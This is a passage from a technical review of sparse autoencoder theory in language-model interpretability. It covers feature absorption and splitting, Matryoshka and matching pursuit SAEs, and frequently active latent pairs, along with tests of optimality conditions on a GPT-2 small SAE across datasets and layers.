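Partial absorption can also occur in a strict hierarchy if the broader source varies in strength. A single labrador latent adds a and b in a fixed ratio, so the dog latent has to make up the difference when "dog" is unusually strong. In the corresponding experiment, with the narrower source at strength 1, the broad latent was 0.22 when the broader source had strength 1 and zero when it had strength 0.75. The narrow latent was therefore sometimes on while the broad one was off, so the latents did not form a strict hierarchy even though their sources did.

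Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty. With TopK, a small tilt has no benefit because both latents still count towards k, but full absorption lets another latent be active. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents per input rather than the number for each input.

### Splitting as a set of exclusive categories

Suppose the dictionary also has a latent for poodles, and each dog token has at most one breed. Full absorption leaves three latents, "labrador", "poodle" and "dog of some other kind". No two are ever on together, so they are exclusive categories, which the convex-hull condition allows under much weaker requirements. Their vectors all share the direction a, so the cosines between them are positive, and the categories satisfy the condition however common they are, as long as some tokens contain no dog.

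If every breed has its own latent, no dogs are left for the "other" latent, and the result is splitting. Dorrell therefore regards absorption as splitting with one leftover category. For "starts with S", that category contains the words beginning with S without their own latents.

This also explains why both patterns become more common as dictionaries grow. A small dictionary doesn't have room for every breed, so a single "dog" latent reduces the reconstruction error more than a latent for one breed would. Once a larger dictionary has a latent for a breed, absorbing the dog direction into it reduces the sparsity penalty.

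Feature splitting is easier to work with than absorption. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lower-case l, which together could still identify words starting with L. With absorption, a researcher might have to find hundreds of latents for individual words, and cannot tell from the main latent that they exist. If ten breeds each make up 5% of dog tokens and the latent for each breed has absorbed the dog direction, the "dog" latent misses half of all dog tokens. Chanin and colleagues consider this a serious problem for using a latent to monitor behaviour such as bias or deception.

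### What a missing latent implies about the network

In the calculation, the network represents "dog" perfectly, because a direction a is present for every dog and a linear probe could read it. The SAE still has no latent that is on for every dog, so the absence of such a latent is not evidence that the network lacks the concept. Dorrell makes this point about base64, where feature splitting might suggest that networks don't encode hierarchies.

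The first-letter experiments provide direct evidence that the model had a direction for "starts with S" and used it on the word "short", where the SAE's main latent for S was off. Linear probes classified first letters better than the SAE latents did, and removing the "short" latent affected spelling only through its component along that direction.

But splitting doesn't prove that the network has the broad concept either. A sparse autoencoder could also learn one latent per breed if the network had separate, unrelated directions for labradors and poodles. The dictionary vectors can help distinguish the two cases. If the breeds' own directions are perpendicular and each latent has fully absorbed "dog", the vectors for "labrador" and "poodle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both contain the shared direction a. Without a shared direction, the similarity would be zero. But it could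 also be high because the breeds' own directions are alike, so a probe and an intervention, like those used for "short", are better evidence.

### Changing the objective

Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the SAE's size or sparsity wouldn't be enough to prevent absorption, as we would expect if the objective itself causes it.

Till proposed discouraging absorption by adding a penalty on the cosine similarity between dictionary vectors. The absorbed labrador vector, for example, has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the dog vector. The penalty would also penalise an accurate dictionary if the network gives related concepts similar directions. A reader of the post tried a version of the penalty on a one-layer model, using 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, but this score doesn't measure whether the latents were closer to the model's own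 features.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) changed the SAE objective to sum the reconstruction errors of nested sets of latents, each of which reconstructs the activation on its own.

Suppose the smallest set contains the dog latent but not the labrador latent. On a labrador token, this set's squared error is 1 if the dog latent is 1, and 2 if absorption has switched it off. At λ = 0.1, full absorption reduces the L1 penalty by only about 0.12, so it no longer lowers the total loss. A small tilt still lowers it, but the best tilt is only about 0.09.

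Bussmann and colleagues trained these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents, in nested sets that started at 2,048. They compared them with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at an average of 40 active latents:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training their Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer, but these SAEs generally improved or held steady on the benchmarks as the dictionary grew, while other types often got worse. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a general latent for female words and latents for individual names.

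These results strongly suggest that much of the absorption in ordinary SAEs comes from the objective, but they don't show that Matryoshka SAEs recover the network's own hierarchy. The nested errors protect a broad latent only if it belongs to a smaller set than the narrow one, so they don't help when the parent and child both fall within the first 2,048 latents. Each small set also has too few latents, so feature hedging can mix some of b into the dog latent's vector. The larger sets move the vector only part of the way back towards a.

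On *SynthSAEBench*, too, Matryoshka SAEs did better than the other SAEs but recovered the sources imperfectly. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested objective doesn't guarantee that an SAE will learn the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Changing how the code is computed

Matching pursuit SAEs instead change the encoder so that it chooses latents one at a time. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) designed one in which the part of the input left over after each step is perpendicular to the dictionary vector just used. They intended it for hierarchies in which concepts at different levels have perpendicular directions, as "dog" and "labrador" do here, while concepts at the same level can overlap.

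Costa and colleagues tested the matching pursuit SAE on synthetic trees of concepts, varying how similar the concepts on each level were. They report that it preserved the structure both within and between levels, while the other SAEs, including ones trained with hierarchical objectives, did not. Bussmann and colleagues found in a toy experiment that a Matryoshka SAE recovered a tree with only small errors. These results seem to conflict, but they come from different tests, since Costa and colleagues deliberately made concepts on the same level similar and measured how well the SAE reproduced those similarities.

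The new encoder doesn't remove the reason for absorption, which can still lower the error when the number of steps is limited. If the dictionary contains a and b, the encoder needs two steps to reconstruct a labrador token. If the dictionary instead contains a and the normalised sum of a and b, the encoder needs only one step and can use the other for something else. Any improvement therefore has to come from how training proceeds with this encoder, and it may not carry over to other data.

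On *SynthSAEBench* it did not, since the matching pursuit latents matched the sources poorly. Costa and colleagues also tested their method on large vision and vision-language models, where it found features that SAEs with linear encoders missed. Those models have no known tree to compare with, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the broad concepts kept latents of their own.

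## Concepts left out, concepts that are often active, and very large dictionaries

"Dog" and "labrador" compete when a dictionary is meant to have a separate latent for each. The same kind of argument applies when a concept has no latent and remains in the residual. Dorrell uses it to work out which missing concepts do not affect the existing latents.

### What a dictionary can leave in the residual

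Suppose the residual contains a pattern with direction u and a value s on each activation. We center s so that its mean is zero, and write σ² for its variance. Let θ be the angle between u and the dictionary vector of some latent d. We also assume the pattern is uncorrelated with the rest of the residual, just as the residual's principal components are uncorrelated with one another.

Now add ε times s to latent d. The average squared error changes by −2εσ² cos θ, so it falls if the two directions are similar. The total of d's values stays the same, because s averages zero. But d drops below zero wherever it was off and s is negative. As with the convex-hull condition, raising all of d's values until the lowest is zero again adds to the L1 penalty. If we subtract the pattern instead, the highest value of s determines the cost. Neither change lowers the loss, to first order, when

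λ · (lowest s while d is off) ≤ −σ² cos θ ≤ λ · (highest s while d is off).

Unlike the convex-hull condition, this one depends on λ. A higher penalty lets a dictionary leave more in the residual.

To see what the condition allows, suppose λ = 0.1 and a missing concept has a strength of 1 when fully present and is present on about 10% of tokens. Its strength then has an average of about 0.1 and a variance of about 0.09.

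| What the missing concept does while latent d is off | Values of s while d is off | Cosines that satisfy the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Comes and goes freely | −0.1 to 0.9 | −1 to 0.11 |
| Appears only weakly, with a strength of at most 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.11 to 0.11 |
| Never appears | −0.1 | 0.11 only |

A concept that varies independently can stay in the residual if its direction is perpendicular to the dictionary vector or points away from it. If its component along the vector is greater than 0.11, latent d can lower the loss by activating when the missing concept is present.

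The second case is what Dorrell calls a soft hierarchy. In Dorrell's example, the dictionary has a latent for "daytime" but none for "yellow", which is strong only in daytime. If the two directions point apart, subtracting "yellow" from the daytime latent reduces the error. The subtraction can push the latent below zero only where "yellow" is on and "daytime" is off. "Yellow" is always weak there, so the penalty is small and the dictionary is unstable. If the two directions are similar, adding "yellow" reduces the error instead, and the penalty comes from activations where both concepts are off. That penalty is the same as for an unrelated concept, so a soft hierarchy tightens only one of the two limits.

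Suppose "dog" has a latent but "labrador" does not. Labrador never appears while the dog latent is off, so its range there shrinks to one value. Dorrell concludes that the dog vector must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. The equation for the best dictionary shows why. When the dog latent's deviations from its average are multiplied by the residuals and added up, the sum must point along the dog vector. Labradors occur only where the dog latent is on, so with a pure dog vector the sum would also contain some of the labrador direction, and the equation would not hold.

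This tilt is a case of feature hedging, and the reverse of feature absorption. Hedging needs only a correlation between the two concepts, which also shows a limit of the condition on ranges. So a concept that varies freely can remain in the residual, but part of its direction may still end up in the vectors of correlated latents.

The condition covers changes to latents already in use. A spare latent could still represent the missing concept, which may be absent only because of the dictionary's size and the value of λ.

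### Latents that are on for much of the text

SAE training favors keeping latents off, so it is surprising that some latents are on for 10–50% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Sun and colleagues found that these latents tend to come in opposite pairs. They scored each latent by comparing it with every other latent, multiplying the cosine similarity of the two encoder rows by that of the two dictionary vectors, and keeping the highest product. A score near 1 means that the latent has either a near-exact opposite or a near-duplicate. They found no near-duplicates, so high scores indicate opposite pairs. Most of the frequent latents scored above 0.9, particularly those on for more than 30% of tokens. The pattern held in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs and also in GPT-2.

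Dorrell explains the pairs by solving the simplest case, in which each activation is a single number x. A unit-length dictionary vector can then be only +1 or −1. Latents with the same vector are interchangeable, because moving activity from one to another changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. Even a cluster of unusually large values therefore doesn't need its own latent. Two latents are enough, one for values above the bias b and one for values below it. The best values for these latents are ReLU(x − b − λ) and ReLU(b − x − λ), which an ordinary SAE encoder can compute exactly.

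The optimal bias determines whether both latents are needed. We ignore shrinkage and start with the bias at the lowest value of x, where one latent is enough. If we raise the bias by a small amount δ, that latent falls by δ on every token where x is above its minimum, but a second latent must activate with value δ on every token where x is at its minimum. This lowers the total activation if more tokens are above the minimum than at it. We can repeat this step until x is above the bias on as many tokens as it is below, so the optimal bias is the median of x.

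For example, suppose x is 0 on three tokens and takes the values 1 to 7 on seven others. The values of one latent with a bias of 0 total 28, while those of two opposite latents with a bias of 2 total 22. If x is instead 0 on seven tokens and takes the values 5, 6 and 7 on the other three, the values of one latent with a bias of 0 total 18, while those of two opposite latents with a bias of 1 total 22.

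At small λ, a variable that is at its minimum more than half the time gets one latent. A variable that is at its maximum more than half the time also needs only one, pointing the other way, like the "not French" latent in the earlier example. Other variables generally get two opposite latents. When Dorrell trained ten latents on a single variable that was on most of the time, only two became active, and their values matched the formulas.

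Because the median divides the tokens in half, neither latent in a pair should be on for more than 50% of them. This agrees with the range that Sun and colleagues report. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that most of the frequent latents have an opposite partner that is never on at the same time.

The agreement is less conclusive than it looks, because Dorrell's proof uses an L1 penalty and the SAEs on Gemma 2 2B had JumpReLU or TopK encoders. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that a JumpReLU encoder performs one step of an algorithm that penalizes each active latent equally, whatever its value. Pairs of latents can still make sense under this penalty. Where many values of x lie close together, a constant bias reconstructs them fairly well, so the latents are best left off. If those values are in the middle of the range, the dictionary needs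 one latent for the values above them and another for the values below, but the split need not fall at the median.

#### A flaw in training or a property of the activations

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also found opposite latents among those most often active in GPT-2 small, but suggests a different explanation. The latent in each pair that was active less often seemed uninterpretable. The paper conjectures that optimisation had failed, and that this latent was cancelling spurious activity in its partner.

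Two latents can cancel only when both are active, and the workshop paper found that most pairs are never active together. Sun and colleagues also found that the number of frequent latents levelled off early in training and did not fall afterwards. This and their earlier result, that few frequent latents return after their directions are removed, make a property of the activations the better explanation for Gemma. Some pairs in GPT-2 could still have another cause.

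In GPT-2, the two most frequently active latents look like halves of one variable. One is active on about 40% of tokens and responds more strongly later in a text. The other is active on about 35% and responds more strongly earlier. A position signal split near its middle would produce this pattern.

If the non-negativity constraint causes the pairs, they should disappear when codes can be negative, because one latent can then cover both halves of a line. Dorrell states that they do disappear with an AbsTopK encoder, which keeps the values largest in absolute value, and attributes the finding to Sun and colleagues. The paper by Sun and colleagues doesn't contain such an experiment, so this part of the explanation still needs a direct test.

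Zhu and colleagues give the example of a signed latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". An SAE with non-negative codes would need two latents for the same contrast, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this doubles the dictionary space each such contrast takes up. The evidence that signed codes improve SAEs overall is mixed. Zhu and colleagues report better reconstruction than TopK on four language models, while *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* found worse reconstruction on Pythia-160M and on the vision model DINOv2. Differences in training may explain the conflicting results.

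#### Whether frequent latents stand for concepts

Sun and colleagues could interpret fewer than half of the frequent latents. Some tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, which is relevant to almost every prediction. One pair tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token, and another reconstructed most of the activations' first principal component, the direction in which they vary most.

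Other pairs seemed to stand for different things in different texts. In one text, one latent of a pair was active for facts about a casino and the other for the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along each latent's direction and had a second language model judge which of the two topics the resulting text resembled. For the eleven pairs where this worked best, its judgement was uncertain in 2–5% of cases with examples from the same text, but in 53–80% with examples from other texts. The direction may therefore indicate which of the current topics is active, so readers couldn't identify a single concept from a list of the latent's strongest activations. Sun and colleagues can't exclude an abstract meaning that applies in every text and that nobody has recognised.

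The choice of latents within the frequently active space also seems partly arbitrary. The workshop paper found that training from different random starts gives the same space but different latents. As Sun and colleagues point out, frequent latents are often active together, so another set of axes for the same space can also reconstruct the activations. Frequent latents are good evidence that the network carries information on most tokens, but weaker evidence of how it divides that information up. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues propose keeping such information out of the sparse code by adding a small linear component to the SAE to carry it.

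### Why more latents lead to more splitting

In one dimension, the best dictionary uses at most two latents no matter how many it has, but spare latents are usually worth using in higher dimensions.

When two latents reconstruct an activation with values z₁ and z₂, the weighted sum of their dictionary vectors is shorter than z₁ + z₂, because the vectors have length 1 and point in different directions. A single new latent pointing along that sum can reproduce it with a value equal to the sum's length. The reconstruction stays the same and the penalty falls, just as a single latent for French legal text replaced values of 3 and 4 with a value of 5.

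With unlimited latents, we can do this for every activation, so the best possible dictionary never combines two different vectors on one activation. One optimal solution has a separate latent for each activation in the data, a result that Dorrell traces to a related problem studied by Bach, Mairal and Ponce.

#### When every local minimum is global

Training might not reach such a solution. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) explains that dictionary learning is convex in either the codes or the dictionary when the other is fixed, but not in both together. It can therefore have many local minima that are worse than the global one, whereas a convex problem has none. *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (Bach, Mairal and Ponce, 2008) presents a convex formulation, and Dorrell derives a similar one for non-negative codes.

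For N activations, let Q be the N × N table of dot products between the codes of every two activations. If we use the best dictionary and bias for each set of codes, the loss depends only on Q. For example, in the version of the objective without the unit-norm constraint, the penalty on the codes is proportional to the sum of all the entries in Q. The loss is a convex function of Q, so the loss of the average of two tables is never higher than the average of their losses.

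A dictionary of limited size may not be able to produce the average. To produce it, we divide both sets of codes by √2 and place their latents side by side, which can take twice as many latents as either set used. But a symmetric N × N table has only N(N + 1)/2 separate entries, and by a classical theorem of Carathéodory, this many latents can produce any table that non-negative codes can produce. With at least N(N + 1)/2 latents, the dictionary can produce every average, so the problem is convex and every local minimum is global.

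Ruling out worse local minima would take six latents for three activations, and about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ for the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used. The optimum itself never needs more than one latent per activation.

A global minimum also doesn't necessarily recover sources better. When Bach and colleagues compared their convex formulation with the ordinary one on synthetic data, the convex one had a single minimum but still did worse when codes were very sparse and dictionaries were small. It did better in other settings.

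#### One latent for each ray

Activations in exactly the same direction from the bias can share a latent, which takes a different value on each. The smallest dictionary that reaches the global minimum has one latent for each distinct direction from the bias in which activations lie. Dorrell shows that activations within a distance λ of the bias need no latent, because their loss is lowest when all latents are off.

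The position of the bias affects the number of rays. If each activation has a latent pointing straight at it and λ is small, the total penalty is proportional to the sum of the distances from the bias to the activations. The best bias is therefore the geometric median, the point that minimises this sum. In one dimension this is the ordinary median, and at most two rays start from it.

Whether adding latents can lower the loss depends on the lengths of the residuals. Take an activation whose residual has length r, and add a latent that points along the residual and is on only for this activation, with a small value ε. The squared error falls by about 2rε and the penalty rises by 2λε, so the new latent lowers the loss if r is greater than λ. If no residual is longer than λ, no new latent can help, even one that is on for many activations. Dorrell proves that a local minimum that meets this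 condition is a global minimum across dictionaries of every size. Adding enough unused latents makes the problem convex without changing the loss, so no better solution can exist.

With λ = 0.1, adding a third latent to the dictionary with latents for "not French" and "not legal" lowers the loss, because the residual for French legal text still has a length of about 0.14 after the bias and vectors converge. The best three-latent dictionary has its bias at the geometric median and one latent pointing toward each kind of text. Every residual then has a length of exactly 0.1, and adding more latents would not reduce the loss.

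The threshold for opposite pairs follows from the same test. Suppose a variable has one latent and is at its minimum on a share q of tokens. The residual is λ on tokens where the latent is on. Since the residuals must average zero, the residual at the minimum is −λ(1 − q)/q. If q is less than one half, this residual is longer than λ, so a second latent lowers the loss.

Dorrell also trained a 30-latent dictionary on two-dimensional data arranged in a cross. Only four latents became active, one for each arm. Splitting can therefore stop, but only if the data lie on a limited number of rays. Concepts that form continuous curves don't meet this requirement. For example, every point on a full circle lies on a different ray.

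### How close practical dictionaries come to the limit

Being close to a ray is not enough to pass the test. At an optimum, wherever a latent is on, the residual's component along that latent's vector is exactly λ. If the whole residual is no longer than λ, it has no component in any other direction, so the activation lies exactly on the latent's ray. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, two activations from different contexts will almost never lie on exactly the same ray. For ordinary text, the limiting dictionary would therefore have roughly one latent for every distinct context in the training data.

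Real SAEs are far from this limit. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained had one latent per 61,000 activations or so. Trained SAEs can have hundreds of latents on at a time, while only one needs to be on at the limit. An SAE that Dorrell studied, with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small, left 14% of the variance unexplained. Given its training settings, a typical residual was about 12 times λ, and the test requires even the longest residual to be no more than λ. Some of the excess is due to the encoder's codes not being optimal, but the excess is so large that new latents could still lower the loss considerably.

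The limit of a very large dictionary still shows which latents the objective favours. Suppose activations were sums of a few sources, and a dictionary of the right size had recovered all of them. With more latents available, that dictionary would no longer be optimal. The objective would favour latents for combinations of sources, as Till argued, until each source's own latent was active only when that source occurred alone. So we can't find the number of sources by minimising the loss over dictionaries of every size, and a lower loss in a larger dictionary isn't evidence that its latents are closer to the sources.

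Instead of splitting a concept, a new latent can represent one that a smaller dictionary missed, as about a third did in the experiment by Leask and colleagues. The limit doesn't determine how a dictionary of practical size divides its latents between these two uses. The limit also depends on the L1 penalty. TopK doesn't penalize a latent's value, although replacing two active latents with one still allows another to be active.

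In an SAE trained this way, a latent for "base64" can track that concept accurately, yet a larger dictionary for the same network can replace it with several narrower latents. To call the SAE's latents "the" concepts of the network, we would need a reason other than the training objective to prefer one dictionary size. Peng and colleagues argue that there is a fixed set of atomic features for large SAEs to find.

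## Tests of the optimality conditions on trained autoencoders

No trained SAE can have unlimited latents, but the local conditions apply to dictionaries of any size. To test whether a trained SAE satisfies them despite its encoder, Dorrell examined a public one with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on layer-8 activations of GPT-2 small. The SAE's training data came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For each test dataset, Dorrell took 512 passages of 128 tokens and dropped the first position of each, where activations are outliers, leaving 65,024 tokens.

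### Testing pairs

Let u be a latent's value divided by its average, which is the normalised value v plus 1, so that u is zero when the latent is off. For latents A and B, the convex-hull condition then requires 1 − cos θ to lie within the range of B's u on tokens where A is off. Every pair in the data had some token with both latents off, so the range always started at zero and only its upper end mattered:

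highest u of B while A is off ≥ 1 − cos θ.

The same test applies with A and B exchanged. Dorrell tested every latent that was active on more than 0.5% of tokens, which gave about 14 million ordered pairs. None violated the condition on OpenWebText. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2% raised the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, and there were still no violations.

The theory predicts this result, but almost any pair would pass the test. Suppose B is on for 0.5% of tokens and its vector is perpendicular to A's. B's average over all tokens is then 1/200 of its usual strength when on, so the pair passes if B reaches even 1/200 of that strength on one token where A is off. At the least favourable angle between the vectors, B needs to reach only 1/100 of that strength. The test therefore detects little besides strict hierarchies, in which B is never on without A.

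Unrelated latents hardly ever form a strict hierarchy by chance. If A is on for half the tokens, the probability that 325 independent activations of B all fall on those tokens is about 1 in 10⁹⁸. So nearly all of the 14 million pairs would have passed whether or not the dictionary was optimal. Only pairs where one concept includes another are informative. Nobody knows how many of these there are, and even they can pass because of a single token that breaks the hierarchy.

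The cut-off also matters because almost two-thirds of the latents were active too rarely to be included in even the larger test. Latents for single words, like the one for "short" that had absorbed "starts with S", are often that rare. Testing them would take a much larger sample, because when a latent has only a handful of activations, another latent can easily be active on all of them by chance.

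### Testing sets of latents

A set of latents can violate the condition even when every pair in it passes. Testing a set requires a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. For a target latent d, the program gives a non-negative weight to each token where d is off. For every other latent in the set, the weighted sum of its u values must equal 1 minus the cosine between its vector and d's. The program finds the smallest total weight that meets these constraints. The set passes if this total is at most 1, because any leftover weight can go to a token where all the latents are off.

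For example, suppose each of 20 latents needs a weight of 0.06 when tested alone. If no two are ever on at the same token, the set needs a total weight of 1.2 and fails. If some are on at the same tokens, the same weight can count towards several latents, and the set may pass.

Dorrell tested sets of up to 100 latents and found no violations on OpenWebText, C4 (another collection of web text), English Wikipedia or the Pile (a mixed collection of text and code). For sets of 100, the median total was between 0.19 and 0.26 on all four. However, the search covered only 25 target latents, under 1% of those eligible. Dorrell chose the targets whose pairs came closest to failing, and filled each set with the latents that individually came closest to violating the condition with the target. This is a sensible way to look for violations, but a set can fail through many small contributions that a pairwise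 ranking would miss.

### Text the autoencoder was not trained on

An SAE optimised for one dataset need not satisfy the conditions on another. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to German and French Wikipedia and to Python code, some pairs violated the pairwise condition. A simpler version of the test also found violations on a sample of the Pile.

In the German and French violations, the parent latents respond to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé" or "Le Monde Diplomatique". The children respond to commas or to ordinary English grammatical words such as "that", "which" and "who". On OpenWebText, parent and child are almost never on together. One child was on for 2,129 tokens, and its parent was off on 2,115 of them. In French text, foreign words are everywhere, so the foreign-word latent is on wherever the grammar latents are. This makes the foreign-word latent a parent of the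 comma latent, although neither concept includes the other.

The parent latent in the Python example responds to stray spaces in prose, and the child responds to islands and beaches, as in "Sapelo Island". The two were never on together in English, but in Python the child was on only where the parent was on. A label based on English text is therefore a poor guide to what the child latent does in code.

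Code also produced violations in sets of latents. Two of the 25 targets failed in a mixed sample of code, with sets of 20–25 latents, and three failed in Python, with sets of 21–80. The target latents were on for almost every space used to indent a line, while the other latents in each set were on at different depths of indentation. In the mixed sample, no single pair in these sets needed a weight above 0.14. The pairwise weights for one set added up to 1.8, and the linear program reduced this to 1.09 by using tokens on which several latents were on. No set failed on German or French, although the median totals for sets of 100 were 0.60 in German and 0.57 in French, much higher than in English.

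### Activations from other layers

Dorrell also applied the layer-8 SAE to activations from other layers on the same OpenWebText tokens. The last column of the table shows a test of the residual, explained below. Values above 1 are violations.

| Layer | Variance left unexplained | Violating pairs | Residual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 | 0.63 |
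| 8 (trained on) | 14% | 0 | at most 0.35 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 | 17 |

Every violating pair was a strict hierarchy and appeared in both halves of the sample, so the violations aren't due to a few unusual tokens. Most involved latents that track position in the text. At layer 6, one latent was the parent in 18 of the 22 violations. At layer 8, this latent is on for 6–38% of tokens at each of the first 40 positions and almost never later. At layer 6, it was on for all of those early tokens, so other latents that are only on early in a passage became its children. One of these children was on 1,369 times at layer 8, and the parent was off for 951 of them. At layer 4, a latent for later positions did the same, going from being on for 9–22% of late tokens to being on for 99–100%.

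These results show that a trained SAE can fail the pairwise test, which makes the absence of violations at layer 8 somewhat more meaningful. But they also show that the test can miss poor reconstruction. At layers 7 and 9, the SAE left about twice as much variance unexplained as at layer 8, yet no pair failed. At layer 10, only three pairs failed, even though using the average activation for every token would have been more accurate than the SAE's reconstruction.

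### Testing the residual

The condition on the residual depends on λ, so Dorrell calculated the smallest λ at which it would hold for each pair of a latent and a pattern in the residual, using the 50 directions in which the residual varied most. The residual ratio is the largest of these values divided by the λ used in training, so the SAE passes if the ratio is at most 1.

The training λ differed between activations because training scaled the reconstruction error by the size of the activation. Its median on OpenWebText was 2.32. As a check, Dorrell measured the residual's component along each latent's vector when that latent was on. At an optimum, this component equals λ. It was typically 2.38, and between 2.07 and 2.70 for most latents. This confirms the estimate of λ but is little evidence that the code is optimal on each token, because training a latent's encoder bias is enough to make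 the component match λ on average, even if it is far off on individual tokens.

Dorrell also tested four smaller SAEs, with 768 to 6,144 latents, trained in the same way. At every size, the ratio was 0.19–0.35 on OpenWebText, C4, and English, German and French Wikipedia. It was 0.45–0.81 on the Pile and 1.0–1.9 on code. On code, four of the main SAE's latents exceeded the limit, by only 1–5%. In the SAE with 768 latents, 18 exceeded it, by a factor of up to 1.9. All of these latents were aligned with the residual's main direction, which ran from indentation spaces to fragments of variable and function names. On OpenWebText, most of the same latents responded to formatting and to pieces of characters such as curly quotation marks.

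Passing this test is weak evidence too. The allowed range depends on the residual's most extreme values while a latent is off, so one unusual token can widen it. The theory's most distinctive prediction is that a "dog" latent must take on some of the direction of a missing "labrador" concept. But the 50 main directions are likely to be mixtures of many missing concepts, so the direction of a single concept like "labrador" probably isn't among them. German and French passed easily even though they had violating pairs.

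### Other models and other kinds of autoencoder

All of these measurements come from one small model and one family of SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. The closest evidence from other models is about related predictions.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) considers an SAE whose loss includes a fixed penalty λ for each active latent. Suppose k members of a family, such as kinds of fruit, are present at once, and each adds a component of size α that the shared family direction doesn't cover. Giving each member its own latent adds a penalty of kλ. Using one latent for the whole family adds a penalty of only λ but leaves a squared error of kα², so it gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). Zhang calls this absorption, although here the broad latent replaces the narrow ones instead of failing to activate.

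Zhang tested a consequence of this formula on SAEs for Pythia-160M, using families of words from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The gap between parent and child dictionary vectors followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On held-out families, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91, outside the range produced by 500 random regroupings of the words. Dorrell's pairwise counts would be easier to interpret with such a random baseline. But Zhang's prediction assumes a particular model of the data, so its success doesn't replicate Dorrell's results.

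Other types of SAE have different objectives, and the evidence on whether their latents form hierarchies is mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) linked related latents into parents and children. In TopK SAEs, the children were rarely on at the same time as their parents, as we would expect from Dorrell's condition, although its derivation doesn't cover TopK. In an SAE with a hierarchy built into its architecture, the children were often on at the same time as their parents.

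*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) found apparent parent-child pairs of latents in several types of SAE, but many of the pairs had unrelated meanings. In one of the paper's own SAEs, a latent with no clear meaning was active on 20% of tokens. For most of the narrower latents that could be interpreted, it was active on every token that activated them. In another, a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", was weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", which made a latent for political words look like its child. Dorrell's test is also sensitive to weak activations, because a stray activation of the parent can create a violation and a stray activation of the child can hide one. *Tree SAE* criticises measuring the share of a child's activations on which the parent is also active, but this measure would at least show how close a pair that passes Dorrell's test comes to a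 strict hierarchy.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports that dictionaries from its modified TopK SAE approximately satisfy restricted isometry. This property helps establish whether a known dictionary determines the code, but not whether the dictionary is optimal.

### Checking an autoencoder against new data

Dorrell suggests that the conditions could serve as a diagnostic, because violations become more common as the test data move further from the training data. Such a check is needed because the latents an SAE learns depend on its training data. Among the training settings that *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compared, the choice of dataset had the largest effect on which latents the SAEs learned.

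As a general warning, reconstruction error takes less compute than the pairwise test and is more sensitive. It rose at all five other layers, while the pairwise test detected a problem at only three. A violation does identify particular latents, such as the foreign-word latent in French text. But comparing how often each latent is on in the two datasets would also have found that latent, with one comparison per latent instead of millions of pairs. The sets of indentation latents are a better argument for Dorrell's approach, because they involve relations among many latents that firing rates don't capture.

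An SAE can also violate the conditions when its reconstruction is perfect. Suppose an SAE has accurate latents for "French" and "legal", and we apply it to an archive in which every legal text is in French. It reconstructs as well as before, but the "legal" latent is now active only when the "French" latent is, which violates the condition. If we trained a new SAE on the archive, its "French" latent would tend to miss the legal texts because of absorption, so the old SAE is better for finding French text. A violation shows that a different dictionary would do better on the training objective for the new data, but that may not be a reason to replace the old one.

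Dorrell's tests can't judge individual inputs, because whether one latent is ever on without another is a property of a whole dataset. Researchers have proposed other methods for this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a TopK SAE to classify a single input as coming from the training distribution or not. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) derives measures of shift for individual inputs from SAEs, and reports that small shifts in prompts, detectable with these measures, can lower a language model's benchmark scores.

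## What the encoder adds to the problem

Dorrell's conditions describe a dictionary whose codes are the best possible for every activation. An SAE's encoder has to compute its codes with only one linear step and one simple nonlinearity. If the encoder can't turn on a concept's latent at the right times, the SAE can miss that concept even though an ideal dictionary would include it. Training also fits the dictionary to the encoder's codes, so errors in the codes can distort the dictionary vectors too.

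### Why latents have to inhibit one another

For a fixed dictionary of unit-length vectors, with the bias at zero, the code that minimises the objective satisfies, for every latent j,

zⱼ = max(0, wⱼ · x − λ − sum over i ≠ j of (wⱼ · wᵢ)zᵢ).

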